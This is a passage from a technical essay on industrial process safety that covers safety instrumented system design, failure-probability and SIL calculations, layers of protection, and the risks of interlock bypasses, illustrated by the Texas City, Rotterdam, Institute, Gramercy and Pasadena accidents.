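On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. It began when workers overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower during a start-up. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that the tower had no automatic shutdown or interlock for high level, so preventing an overfill depended on alarms, procedures and operators. BP had also not set an upper operating limit for the level.

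The level transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. During the night shift, operators filled the tower until the reading was 99%, although the procedure called for 50%. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 am and stayed on until the explosion, so it could not warn operators again as the level rose. A second, separate alarm never sounded because worn parts had jammed it.

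Operators often ran the liquid level high during start-ups. If the level dropped too far, the flow to the furnace could fail, and an automatic trip would shut the furnace down to protect its tubes. The unit had no trip to protect against too much liquid.

The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 am. After a confused exchange about where to send the product, the operator at the control board kept the tower's outlet valve closed. The level transmitter worked by buoyancy and had the wrong calibration for this liquid, so once it was submerged, its reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. This matched the operator's expectation that the level would fall during heating.

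| Time | Level according to the transmitter | Actual level, as CSB later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Residue inside the sight glass had made it useless for years, so nobody could check the level by eye. At 12:42 pm the board operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the outlet valve, but no liquid flowed out until 12:59. The liquid was hot by then, and it warmed the incoming feed as it passed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents expanded, and at about 1:14 pm they spilled into the pipe at the top.

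The pressure opened three relief valves, which sent 51,900 gallons of flammable liquid towards an old drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. The operators cut the fuel to the furnace but did not stop the feed to the tower, and liquid soon shot out of the stack. Its vapour ignited at about 1:20 pm, most likely at an idling pickup truck. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

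The operators had more than three hours that morning, far beyond any of the minimum response times above, but their instruments misled them. An automatic shut-off would have needed its own working level sensor, and the refinery maintained its instruments so poorly that this sensor might have failed too. CSB recommended independent, highly reliable safety systems for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences. HSE had recommended a similar device, such as an automatic feed shut-off, after a tower overfilled at a Welsh refinery in 1994.

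### Letting people stop the process early

A trip responds only to the variables its designers chose. Rajeshkumar M. describes a reactor with rising pressure and a leak at a pipe joint. The pressure has set off an alarm but is still below the trip setting, so the safety system does nothing. An operator who knows about the leak can press a shutdown button, which closes the feed and releases the pressure. IEC 61511's guidance treats such a button, and everything else needed for the manual action, as part of the safety function. The company therefore has to specify and validate the operator's part in it too.

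People can also recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Bridges and colleagues count this among the main reasons for using human responses. To catch a false alarm, an operator needs time to check and at least one instrument they can trust.

ONR's guide gives operators more freedom to start a protective action than to stop one. They may start a safety system before its automatic signal arrives, and they may step in during the first thirty minutes if the system does not work properly. The design should prevent them from cancelling a correct action while the signal for it persists. This guards against errors that operators have made in real accidents.

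## The separate safety system and how its reliability is calculated

A trip that needs nobody's approval can still fail when needed. If a process reaches its trip setting only once in ten years, few of the staff will ever have seen it happen, so engineers estimate the chance that the safety instrumented system (SIS) will fail on demand. That chance depends partly on how separate the SIS is from the control system.

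### How separate is separate enough

The current edition of IEC 61511 requires the SIS to be separate from and independent of the control system only to the extent needed for its own safety integrity. In Kenexis's podcast on the standard, Marszal remarks that the committee backpedals within that sentence. The 2003 edition, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, placed the same duty on the control system instead of the SIS.

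The rule applies only if the company does not intend to also build its control system to the safety standard. A company that does so can run one combined system, but its staff would then need a management-of-change review every time an operator wanted to change a set point. Marszal knows of companies that have done this but can think of virtually no reason to do so.

The guidance that accompanied the 2003 edition, in another reprint by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also gives practical reasons for keeping two systems. Engineers need to change and maintain the control system without putting a trip at risk. Assessors can check a small system with a few fixed jobs more easily than a large one, so the guidance recommends that the SIS include only the actions the hazard requires.

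The control system and the SIS can share sensors, valves, logic units and wiring. If they share a sensor, a single fault, such as a stuck thermometer, can mislead both. Sharing a valve is little better. Designers can let the SIS override the controller by fitting a solenoid that cuts off the valve's air supply at the actuator, past the point where the controller's signal arrives. But if the valve has jammed, neither system can close it. According to the guidance, companies find it difficult to justify a shared sensor or valve even for the least demanding safety functions.

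Signals can flow from the SIS to the control system with much less risk. The SIS thermometer can send a copy of its reading through an isolator, a device that stops electrical faults from travelling back. The control system then compares the copy with its own thermometer's reading and raises an alarm if the two disagree. With three SIS sensors, the controller can use the middle reading, so that one bad sensor doesn't upset the process and cause a demand.

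Two separate thermometers of the same model protect against a random fault in one of them, but a design flaw or a corrosive vapour may ruin both. Using different models reduces that risk, but technicians make more mistakes on unfamiliar equipment. Partly for that reason, the guidance accepts identical equipment for most functions. It also warns that buying from two manufacturers achieves little if both instruments connect to the process in the same way. A sticky liquid that blocks one narrow connecting pipe will probably block the other.

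### Products that bring the two systems together

Suppliers sell control and safety equipment as a package, so buyers need only one set of spare parts, one programming tool and one company to call. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) sorts arrangements of control and safety systems by how much the two have in common.

| Arrangement | What the two systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
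| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the computer that engineers use to program them |
| Common | The logic unit itself, and sometimes the racks that hold the input and output modules |

Integrated systems were increasingly prevalent in 2017, while common ones were still few. All four arrangements could carry third-party certification to IEC 61508.

The integrated products have a reasonable argument in their favour. A company that buys from two suppliers more or less assumes that their design teams will make different mistakes. A single supplier has to address the risk of shared mistakes openly, typically by using different hardware and software in the control and safety halves, and an outside body certifies the result. However, the certificate covers only the product. The same engineer may program both halves, and the same technician may maintain them,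 so a misunderstanding can end up in both. The 61508 Association therefore wants separate documents and test procedures for the SIS, and preferably separate teams. Part of the separation then depends on staffing instead of hardware, and a staff shortage can weaken it without anyone deciding to.

A shared network also gives an attacker a route from one system to the other. Some traffic has to cross between the two systems. Most of it flows from the SIS to the operators' screens, but Marszal names two commands that routinely go the other way, bypass and reset. An accidental bypass disables the safety function just as a fault would.

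### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511 grades each safety function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction, so a function that fails on one demand in 200 makes the accident 200 times less frequent.

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
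| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to functions with at most one demand a year. If demands are more frequent, the time between tests matters less than how often the SIS fails, and the standard grades the function by its dangerous failures per hour.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve. When a manufacturer advertises a "SIL 2 transmitter", the label can only mean that the transmitter is suitable for functions up to SIL 2. If several functions share a device, the device must meet the highest SIL among them. In Marszal's furnace example, low air flow, high fuel pressure and low fuel pressure all close the same fuel valves. If the air-flow trip is SIL 3, the valves must meet SIL 3.

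SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the standard, companies should avoid it where they reasonably can, because it is hard to keep equipment that reliable for decades. According to Kenexis, Marszal has come across one case in thirty years, and the solution was two independent SIL 2 functions.

### One device between two tests

A normally open shut-off valve can fail to close, close too slowly, leak when closed, or close when nothing is wrong, according to *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The last fault causes a spurious trip. The others are dangerous, and most of them stay hidden because a valve stuck open looks the same as a working one.

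Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T the time between proof tests. Suppose that each test finds every fault and that technicians repair it at once. Straight after a test the chance of a hidden fault is zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it has grown to λT. A demand may arrive at any moment in between, so the average chance is half the final value:

PFD = λT/2

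For a valve with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one hidden fault in 57 years, and a test every year (8,760 hours):

PFD = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

The valve would fail on about one demand in 114, which is within SIL 2. That means it spends an average of 77 hours a year out of action without anyone knowing. Any hours the function spends in bypass are additional.

The calculated PFD is proportional to the test interval, so it is valid only if the plant carries out the tests on schedule. Marszal describes a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full test of certain valves every six months. A full test meant closing the valves, which the staff could not do while the unit was running, and the unit shut down only once every four years. Luckily, the refinery had fitted two valves in series, and a new calculation showed that a test every four years was enough.

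Faults that the equipment reports itself do much less harm than hidden ones. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses an illustrative repair time of one day and a test interval of six months. With these figures, a reported fault disables the device for a day, and a hidden one for three months on average. Designers can claim this benefit only if the report triggers a response. Marszal found many finished systems where the calculation took credit for the sensors' self-checks, but the logic unit carried on as normal when a sensor signalled that its reading was bad.

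A safety function needs its sensor, logic and valve all to work, so its PFD is approximately the sum of theirs. If the example tank's thermometer and feed valve each have a PFD of 0.0088 and the logic unit has 0.0005, the total is about 0.018. That puts the function in SIL 1, even though the thermometer and valve would each qualify for SIL 2. As in this example, sensors and valves, which sit in the heat and dirt of the process, usually contribute far more to the total than the logic does.

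The same figures show that sharing a valve makes accidents more frequent. If the control loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and there is a separate shut-off valve, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about once in 1,100 years, ignoring sensor and logic failures. If a single valve serves both systems and jams open once in 57 years, each jam disables control and protection together, so accidents happen at least once in 57 years.

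### Two devices with the same weakness

The usual way to improve on 0.0088 is to fit a second valve in the same pipe, so that either can stop the flow. This arrangement, called one-out-of-two, fails only if both valves have failed. The probability of that is higher than the 0.00008 obtained by multiplying 0.0088 by itself.

That answer is slightly too low even for fully independent valves. If technicians test both on the same day, both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. The chance that both have failed by time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or 0.0001, over the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the factor of three another way. A double fault lasts T/3 on average before a test reveals it, compared with T/2 for a single fault, because it begins only when the second valve fails, with less of the interval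 left. Double faults occur at a rate of λ²T, and multiplying that by T/3 also gives (λT)²/3.

The larger error comes from assuming independence. Both valves carry the same liquid, take air from the same compressor and probably depend on the same technician. A common-cause failure disables both, and engineers allow for it with a factor β, the share of a device's hidden dangerous faults that strike its twin too. The formula becomes:

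PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers two separate faults that happen to overlap. The second treats the common-cause faults as if they belonged to one device, because against such a fault the pair is no better than a single valve. With β = 5%:

PFD = 0.00009 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0005

The pair reaches SIL 3, and common causes account for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. Many engineers drop the factor (1 − β), which is close to 1. Groot does so too, which changes the result here by only about 2%.

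The value of β matters a great deal more:

| β | PFD of the pair | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 2% | 0.0003 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.00096 | 3, barely |
| 15% | 0.0014 | 2 |

Common-cause failures are too rare for anyone to measure β on one pair of valves. One Norwegian study, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), estimated it for types of equipment from operating experience. The Norwegian data handbook *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) later updated the values. Even good industry averages are a poor guide to a plant where, for instance, one person calibrates every sensor on the same morning with the same faulty gauge.

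In this model, adding a third valve in series lowers the PFD only from 0.0005 to about 0.0004, because the overlap term almost vanishes but the common-cause term stays at 0.00044. This is somewhat pessimistic, since a cause that disables two valves may leave the third working. *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) corrects for this by multiplying the common-cause term by a factor that depends on the arrangement. Reducing β usually helps more than adding a valve, for example by using a different type of valve, a separate air supply, or tests on different days by different people.

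### Voting

Two sensors in a one-out-of-two arrangement trip the plant if either detects danger. This makes a missed trip unlikely, but either sensor can shut the plant down by mistake. Requiring both sensors to detect danger (two-out-of-two) nearly eliminates spurious trips, but a single dead sensor will then prevent a real one.

Two-out-of-three voting is the standard compromise. The logic unit trips when any two of three sensors report danger, so it can tolerate one sensor that stays silent and equally one that raises a false alarm. The function fails if any two sensors have failed. Three sensors make three possible pairs, each contributing ((1 − β)λT)²/3, so the formula is:

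PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

To compare the arrangements, suppose each sensor has the same λ, T and β as the valves above. Suppose also that each sensor sends a false trip signal once every 20 years, that technicians repair it within a day, and that 5% of false signals come from a cause that affects all the sensors.

| Arrangement | PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0088 | Once in 20 years |
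| One-out-of-two | 0.0005 | Once in about 10 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.017 | Once in about 400 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0007 | Once in about 400 years |

Two-out-of-three voting protects slightly less well than one-out-of-two and needs a third sensor, but it avoids nearly all the spurious trips. Common causes account for most of the two-out-of-three figure in both columns. Without them, the spurious trip rate would be about once in 24,000 years.

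In NTNU lecture notes, a "spurious operation" is a false signal from one channel, and a "spurious trip" occurs only when the whole safety function acts. With a single sensor, the two always occur together. When several channels vote, most spurious operations lead only to a repair.

Spurious trips are a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Each leads to a restart, and plants are vulnerable during startup, which is when the Texas City explosion happened. A plant with several dozen trip functions, each set to act on the slightest sign of danger, would restart often.

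Two-out-of-three voting is rare for valves because it would require branching pipes. Plants usually put two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow. An example in the 2003 guidance combines two-out-of-three sensors, two-out-of-three logic and one-out-of-two valves, giving a PFD of about 0.0003.

### How much reduction a plant needs

The formulas give the PFD of a design. To find the PFD the plant needs, many companies use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The team takes one cause of one accident from the hazard study, estimates how often it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. The safety function's PFD must be low enough to bring the result down to a target frequency.

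Consider a vessel in which pressure rises slowly enough to give an operator half an hour after the alarm.

| Step | Frequency or chance | Accidents per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| The operator does not respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The relief valve does not open | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Target | | 0.000001 |

The safety function must therefore have a PFD of at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.01. A PFD of exactly 0.01 counts as SIL 1, and anything lower is SIL 2.

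A design like the example tank's, with one sensor and one valve, has a total of 0.018 and would miss this target. A second valve reduces the total to 0.0098, which barely meets it. Adding a second sensor as well reduces the total to about 0.0016.

The inputs vary widely in authority. For the loop, IEC 61511 does not let a company assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, unless the control system meets the safety standard. The 0.1 for the operator is the working convention, which British regulators also accept, and the 0.01 for the relief valve is only an illustration. The target comes from the company or from national rules, since the standard does not set a tolerable risk. The answer is accurate only to about a factor of ten, so its second digit means little.

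The required PFD is also sensitive to which safeguards the team counts. An operator at the stirred tank would have only about five minutes to respond, which is too short to earn the full tenfold credit. Without that credit, the safety function would need a PFD of 0.001. If the relief valve could not handle a runaway reaction either, as at Jacksonville, the required PFD would be 0.00001, the lowest anyone may claim for a single safety function under IEC 61511. It would then be sensible to change the process, perhaps by feeding the tank so slowly that little unreacted liquid can collect.

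Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm on the pressure vessel uses the same transmitter as the control loop, for example, and half of all loop failures begin in that transmitter, the alarm will not sound in those cases. The operator's overall chance of failing to respond then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Accidents become 5.5 times as frequent as the target allows, an increase that the original table would not show.

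For this reason, the current standard limits how many times a team may count the control system. Marszal explains on Kenexis's podcast that a control function may reduce the risk by at most a factor of 10. If a control system failure started the event, the team may count only one further layer that runs through that system, which in the example is the alarm. If something else started it, such as a pump breaking down, the team may count two. Marszal's own fault-tree calculations support the limit. Two such layers that share only the central processor can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third cannot bring the total to 1,000.

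Adding a spare processor does not exempt a control system from the rule. In most control systems the spare takes over when the main processor reports a fault, so an unreported fault never triggers the switch. Safety controllers instead run their processors in parallel and continuously compare the results.

Two safety systems can also fail together. Two copies of the design with a PFD of 0.0003 share technology, specification, maintenance staff and exposure to lightning and frost, so the guidance does not accept multiplying their risk reduction factors of about 3,300 to get ten million. The preferred second system is a simple one made of different parts, such as one switch, a relay and one valve, which reduces risk by a factor of 130 by itself. Multiplying this by the first system's factor gives about 430,000, though the true figure will be somewhat lower. For the same reason, some reactors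 have a second means of shutdown that works on a different principle.

Each layer must also be able to prevent the same accident in time. A team might combine a SIL 2 pressure trip with a SIL 1 level trip to protect a vessel from bursting. But the vessel may already be above its pressure limit by the time the level trip acts, in which case the level trip adds no protection, however reliable its sensor is.

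### What the arithmetic leaves out

All these formulas describe equipment that was correct when installed and later broke. They do not account for a trip setting that is too high, a valve too slow for the process, a programming error, or a hazard the team never thought of. Engineers call these systematic failures. They do not occur at a constant rate λ, proof tests seldom reveal them, and every copy of the device has the same fault.

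If one safety function in a hundred had a specification error that made it useless, the average PFD across the plant would rise by about 0.01. That increase, which the calculation leaves out, is about twenty times the PFD of 0.0005 calculated for functions built with paired devices. Real error rates are hard to find, and according to a note in the standard, engineers can assess many systematic causes only by judgement.

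IEC 61511 addresses the problem partly with crude rules about hardware. It sets a minimum amount of redundancy for the higher SILs, and a favourable calculation does not by itself exempt a company from it. Marszal describes these minimums as the committee's guard against bad arithmetic. They can also protect against some systematic hardware faults, since two devices with the same flaw may not fail at the same time, but they don't help if the specification is wrong.

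The standard relies on procedure for the rest. People have to check the output of each life-cycle stage against the stage before. If a designer finds that a trip needs an extra function, the change should go back into the specification for approval before anyone programs it. Marszal says a shocking number of people skip this step because they think they already know what the system should do, and then rewrite the specification to match.

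The competence rules require a company to identify the skills each task needs and at what level, compare its staff with that list, and train or hire to fill the gaps. The company must also make clear who is responsible for what.

In a functional safety assessment, experienced people judge whether the decisions behind an SIS were good enough. At least one assessment must take place before the hazard is present on the plant. The team needs a senior member from outside the project, partly for objectivity and partly so that the project's managers cannot easily dismiss the findings. That person may work for the same company if the reporting line is separate. An audit is narrower and mainly checks from the records whether staff followed the procedures. IEC set out the assessment rules in more detail in the 2016 edition and added a requirement for management of change.

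Independent assessment is a reasonable answer to specification errors, but it differs from the PFD because nobody can say by what factor it reduces them. The guidance calls assessment a subjective activity and recommends checklists to make it less so. An assessor who trained in the same school as the designer and works from the same hazard study may well miss what the designer missed. A SIL 3 certificate therefore combines a calculated probability for random faults with an unquantified assurance that competent people followed a careful process.

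Under the guidance, companies should also check the calculated part once the plant is running, by comparing the failure rates they assumed with the ones they observe. If a valve type fails more often than expected, the design may have to change. If the process reaches a trip setting three times in a year when the analysis assumed once in ten years, the function may need a higher SIL, even if every trip worked.

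## Bypasses and overrides

A calculated PFD is valid only while the safety function is switched on. Plant staff sometimes have to bypass the function, and while it is off it will fail on every demand. An override is an operator's action that cancels or reverses something the safety system is already doing.

### Why plants need bypasses

Some trips get in the way of start-up. A furnace that heats oil, for example, has a trip that cuts off the burner gas when too little oil flows through its tubes to carry the heat away. While operators are still establishing the flow, it may be below the trip setting, so the trip would keep shutting off the burners.

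Testing and repair cause a similar problem. If a technician tests the logic by feeding a false reading of 100 °C into the example tank's safety system, the system will close the feed valve and may spoil a batch. Replacing the thermometer has the same effect if the logic treats a missing signal as a sign of danger. The technician therefore has to bypass part of the safety function before either job.

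People also bypass interlocks for worse reasons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which lists higher production, an intermittent fault and convenience among the reasons staff defeat interlocks.

### Conditions for a bypass

Many companies treat a bypass as a small, temporary change to the plant. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes two common methods, a bypass permit and a temporary form of management of change. Both require a hazard review and approval by an authorised person. The Center's guidelines, which CSB lists, also call for a time limit, a display of everything currently disabled, and a work permit to make sure staff restore the function afterwards.

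Suppose a technician needs two hours to replace the SIS thermometer on the example tank. The permit has to name some other protection for those two hours. An operator watching the control system's thermometer is a weak substitute, because the operator would have only about five minutes to respond to a loss of cooling. Stopping the feed would be much safer. The current edition of IEC 61511 lets a plant keep running with a bypassed device only if a hazard analysis has found that the substitute measures reduce the risk enough.

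A bypass is easy to forget. An operator who comes on duty halfway through the repair sees a normal temperature, and nothing in the process shows that the trip is off. AIChE therefore advises staff to note every bypass in the unit's logbook and discuss it at shift handover.

The American version of IEC 61511 also requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted in its final report on a 2008 explosion at a Bayer plant. These controls help only if the people who have the keys or passwords follow the procedure.

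### What a reactor's licence allows

A chemical company writes most of these rules for itself. At an American reactor, the technical specifications state how long a protection channel (one sensor and its circuit) may be out of service, and what the operators must do when that time runs out. In the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a plant with one failed power-range neutron channel has 72 hours to put that channel into its tripped state. If it does not, it must shut down the reactor within the next 6 hours. Staff may bypass the failed channel for up to 12 hours while they test the others.

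Tripping a failed channel is a cautious way to deal with it. These reactors typically have four such channels and shut down when any two trip. With one already tripped, a trip in any of the other three will shut the reactor down. This makes spurious shutdowns more likely but preserves protection against the hazard.

Some start-up bypasses at a reactor also end by themselves. One trip guards against a power surge when the reactor is almost shut down, but it would stop every start-up if it stayed active. Operators can block it only after a second set of neutron detectors, meant for higher power, begins to give readings. When power falls again, the trip comes back automatically. The American standard for reactor safety systems, IEEE 603, requires this kind of arrangement for any bypass that depends on the reactor's operating state.

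### What a week of bypass costs

If a safety function spends a fraction b of the year in bypass, and demands are equally likely at any time, its effective PFD is:

b + (1 − b) × PFD

Suppose that a function with the single valve's PFD of 0.0088 (SIL 2) is in bypass for 2% of the year, or about a week:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.029

The week of bypass drops the function to SIL 1 and accounts for about 70% of the risk. To stay within SIL 2, the plant would have to keep total bypass time below 11 hours a year. Better equipment does not help much, because a paired design with a PFD of 0.0005 would still average about 0.02 with the same week of bypass.

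Two further assumptions change the result considerably:

| How the function spends the year | Effective PFD | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Always in service | 0.0088 | 2 |
| A week in bypass, with an operator who fails one time in ten as the substitute | 0.0106 | 1, barely |
| A week in bypass, with no substitute | 0.029 | 1 |
| A week in bypass during start-ups, when demands are ten times as likely | 0.18 | None |

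In the last row, about 17% of the year's demands occur during the week of bypass. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but plants tend to use bypasses when the process is least steady, so the simple formula probably understates the risk.

Bypassing one sensor out of three does far less harm. If the logic ignores one sensor in a two-out-of-three group, the other two must both detect danger to stop the process, and the PFD rises from 0.0007 to 0.017. One week a year in this state raises the average to about 0.001, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If technicians set the bypassed sensor to "tripped" instead, either of the other two can stop the process, and the PFD is about 0.0005.

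### A five-minute timer in Rotterdam

At about 7:30 pm on 21 August 2017, a short circuit stopped a compressor at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam. Within about 15 minutes, all six furnaces in the unit had tripped. The control-room operator and the shift leader decided to restart them while they were still hot, which could avoid a complete shutdown of the unit. One furnace, F-1001, heated liquid that a pump moved from a distillation column through the furnace tubes. The pump failed from overload. Its automatic spare was out for maintenance, which the operator did not know (Marsh, 2022, *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire*).

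The low-flow trip correctly prevented the burners from restarting. At 8:29 pm the staff bypassed it with a switch on a local panel, and the burners came on. For most of the next hour they heated tubes with no liquid flowing through them. A tube split, and at about 9:22 pm the staff discovered a fire. *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts by the Dutch public prosecutors (Openbaar Ministerie), puts the release at just over 109 tonnes of liquid, mostly toluene and xylenes. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

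The refinery had recognised the danger of this bypass several years earlier. According to AIChE, the refinery had programmed its safety system to end a low-flow bypass after five minutes, but it left in place the old manual switches, which had no timer. Operators felt five minutes was too short for the work, so they routinely used the manual switches without following the company's bypass procedure. If the timed bypass had been the only one available, the burners would have gone out at about 8:34 pm, 48 minutes before anyone detected the fire.

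The operators were also working through about 250 alarms every ten minutes. The American alarm standard, ISA 18.2, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator cannot manage. The ergonomists Ruud Pikaar and Niels de Groot point out in SINTEF's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019) that the alarm system gave the pump's failure only second priority, while first-priority alarms peaked at more than 60 in ten minutes.

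The operators assumed that the flow meters were faulty, which may be why they did not look for the cause of the trip. Pikaar and de Groot ask whether the low-flow alarm had often been wrong in the preceding weeks. A history of false alarms would make the operators' assumption much easier to understand.

After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. They also changed every untimed bypass switch to require a supervisor's key.

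### A heater that fell five degrees short

The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, made methomyl, a pesticide ingredient. Some methomyl remained in the used solvent, and the plant destroyed it by heating the solvent in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. Methomyl breaks down at about 135 °C, giving off heat. In a cooler vessel it would build up without breaking down, the same danger as feeding the example tank when it is cold. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough.

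The CSB traced the problem to an earlier change in the minimum solvent temperature. The original design set the minimum at 85 °C, but the methomyl did not break down properly at that temperature. After further studies, the company raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater. Operators told investigators the heater could only reach about 130 °C. During start-ups, some of them bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 or 10 degrees short and opened the feed valve by hand. The incoming methomyl then supplied the remaining heat.

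Bypassing the interlocks worked often enough to become a habit. ISHN's *CSB* (2011), a trade magazine's account of the findings, reports that managers had known about the earlier bypasses, according to the agency's investigations manager, John Vorderbrueggen. The team behind the plant's 2005 hazard study apparently did not know about the heater. It assumed that the interlocks stayed on in every mode of operation, so it recommended no fix.

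In August 2008 the unit was restarting after a long outage, with a new control system and a new residue treater. Operators did not have the password needed to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safeguards. Programmers had also left a second interlock, on solvent circulation, in bypass. At about 4 am on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve to a vessel before anyone had filled it with solvent or heated it.

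Faults elsewhere in the unit had made the feed nearly twice as concentrated as usual. By early evening the vessel was about 30% full, at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then climbed steadily. The heater's steam valve was closed and all the heat was coming from the reaction, but to the operator the rise looked like normal heating. The vessel exploded at 10:33 pm and killed two workers whom the control room had sent to investigate the rising pressure. The cooling system could handle a methomyl concentration of about 0.5%, and CSB estimated that the vessel had contained at least 40%.

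The operators wanted to run a few degrees below the interlock's setting, but they could do so only by switching the interlock off. The bypass was tolerable with solvent at 130 °C, but it left no protection at 60 °C with no solvent. If tests had shown that a second, lower setting was safe for start-up, it would have let the unit start and still blocked the feed that night.

### Keeping the slurry moving

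Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, extracted alumina from bauxite by treating a hot slurry of the ore and caustic soda in a chain of pressure vessels. If the slurry stopped moving, it could set solid in as little as 30 minutes, and the company would then have to halt production and clean out the vessels. Stopping everything, which is the usual safe state, was therefore very expensive for this plant.

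The first vessels had a trip that cut off steam and slurry at high pressure. Its key-operated bypass switches were meant for vessels that were down for maintenance, but Kaiser sometimes used them to keep production going while a vessel was above its trip setting. This is according to the *Report of Investigation Surface Metal Mine (Alumina) Nonfatal Exploding Vessels Accident* by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American alumina plants. The later vessels, called flash tanks, relied on relief valves. Slurry often got into these valves and made them leak, so workers shut them off with the blocking valves on either side. Several times in the year before the accident, the plant ran one tank with all seven of its relief valves blocked, although Kaiser's own documents required four to be in service.

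At 4:43 am on 5 July 1999, an electrical fault stopped every pump in the area, but the gas-fired boilers kept making steam. The control room operator reduced the steam. About ten minutes after the fault, the supervisor took over, bypassed the high-pressure trip and let steam in again to push the slurry along. This followed company policy for a power failure. The relief valves on four of the nine flash tanks were blocked, and hardened slurry had narrowed a large overflow pipe by about 75% in at least one place. At 5:17 am several vessels burst, injuring 29 people.

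The plant tracked blocked valves with daily check sheets and unlabelled white tags. The control room had no display showing which valves were shut. Kaiser could not find many of the records for June and July.

MSHA concluded that managers had known about these practices and condoned them. Kaiser publicly disputed the report (Gray, 2000, *Kaiser blamed for July 5 blast*). The company later paid a $513,000 penalty in a settlement in which MSHA withdrew some orders and modified other findings, according to EHS Today's *Kaiser To Pay $513,000 for Explosion*.

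AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) uses the Gramercy accident to argue that a safeguard that acts much more often than once a year may indicate a fault in the process itself. The relief valves in Gramercy opened and leaked because the process kept sending slurry into them, and blocking the valves did not fix that problem.

### An interlock that stayed off

In May 2018, operators at Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, were starting up a reactor after maintenance and could not drain a methanol rinse from it because someone had left a hand valve closed. While looking for the cause, they disabled an interlock that responded to very high pressure by sending chilled liquid through the reactor's heat exchanger. They found the closed valve, but the start-up went ahead with the interlock still off. Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks but, according to CSB, did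 not use it.

Chilled liquid was circulating much earlier in the start-up than usual, and some of the ethylene gas in the reactor condensed. Nobody noticed the low temperature for eight hours. The company had disabled both of this reactor's low-temperature alarms while trying to reduce nuisance alarms. On the morning of 19 May, the operators heated the reactor to correct the temperature, and the liquid ethylene boiled off and raised the pressure. At 7:37 am one of them started the interlock's cooling action by hand, and the pressure came down. At 8:31 the operator stopped the cooling, and the pressure began to climb again.

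The very-high-pressure alarm sounded at 9:01 am, when the interlock would have acted if it had not been disabled. The emergency relief system opened 87 minutes later and blew ethylene sideways into an area where contractors were working. The gas caught fire, and 23 people were injured. The CSB named the horizontal relief pipe as the cause and the disabled interlock as one of many contributing failures. That ranking seems fair, since the relief system could have opened for several other reasons. But chilled liquid had lowered the pressure earlier that morning, so the interlock would probably have prevented this release.

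The operators could also have opened an emergency valve to send gas to the flare, which burns it safely. They first had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock from the switch. Neither their procedures nor their training covered when to open the valve, and they did not ask for permission until it was too late. Kuraray had made it easier to disable a protective action than to start one. It has since made the emergency valve open automatically.

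### Cutting back the cooling at Three Mile Island

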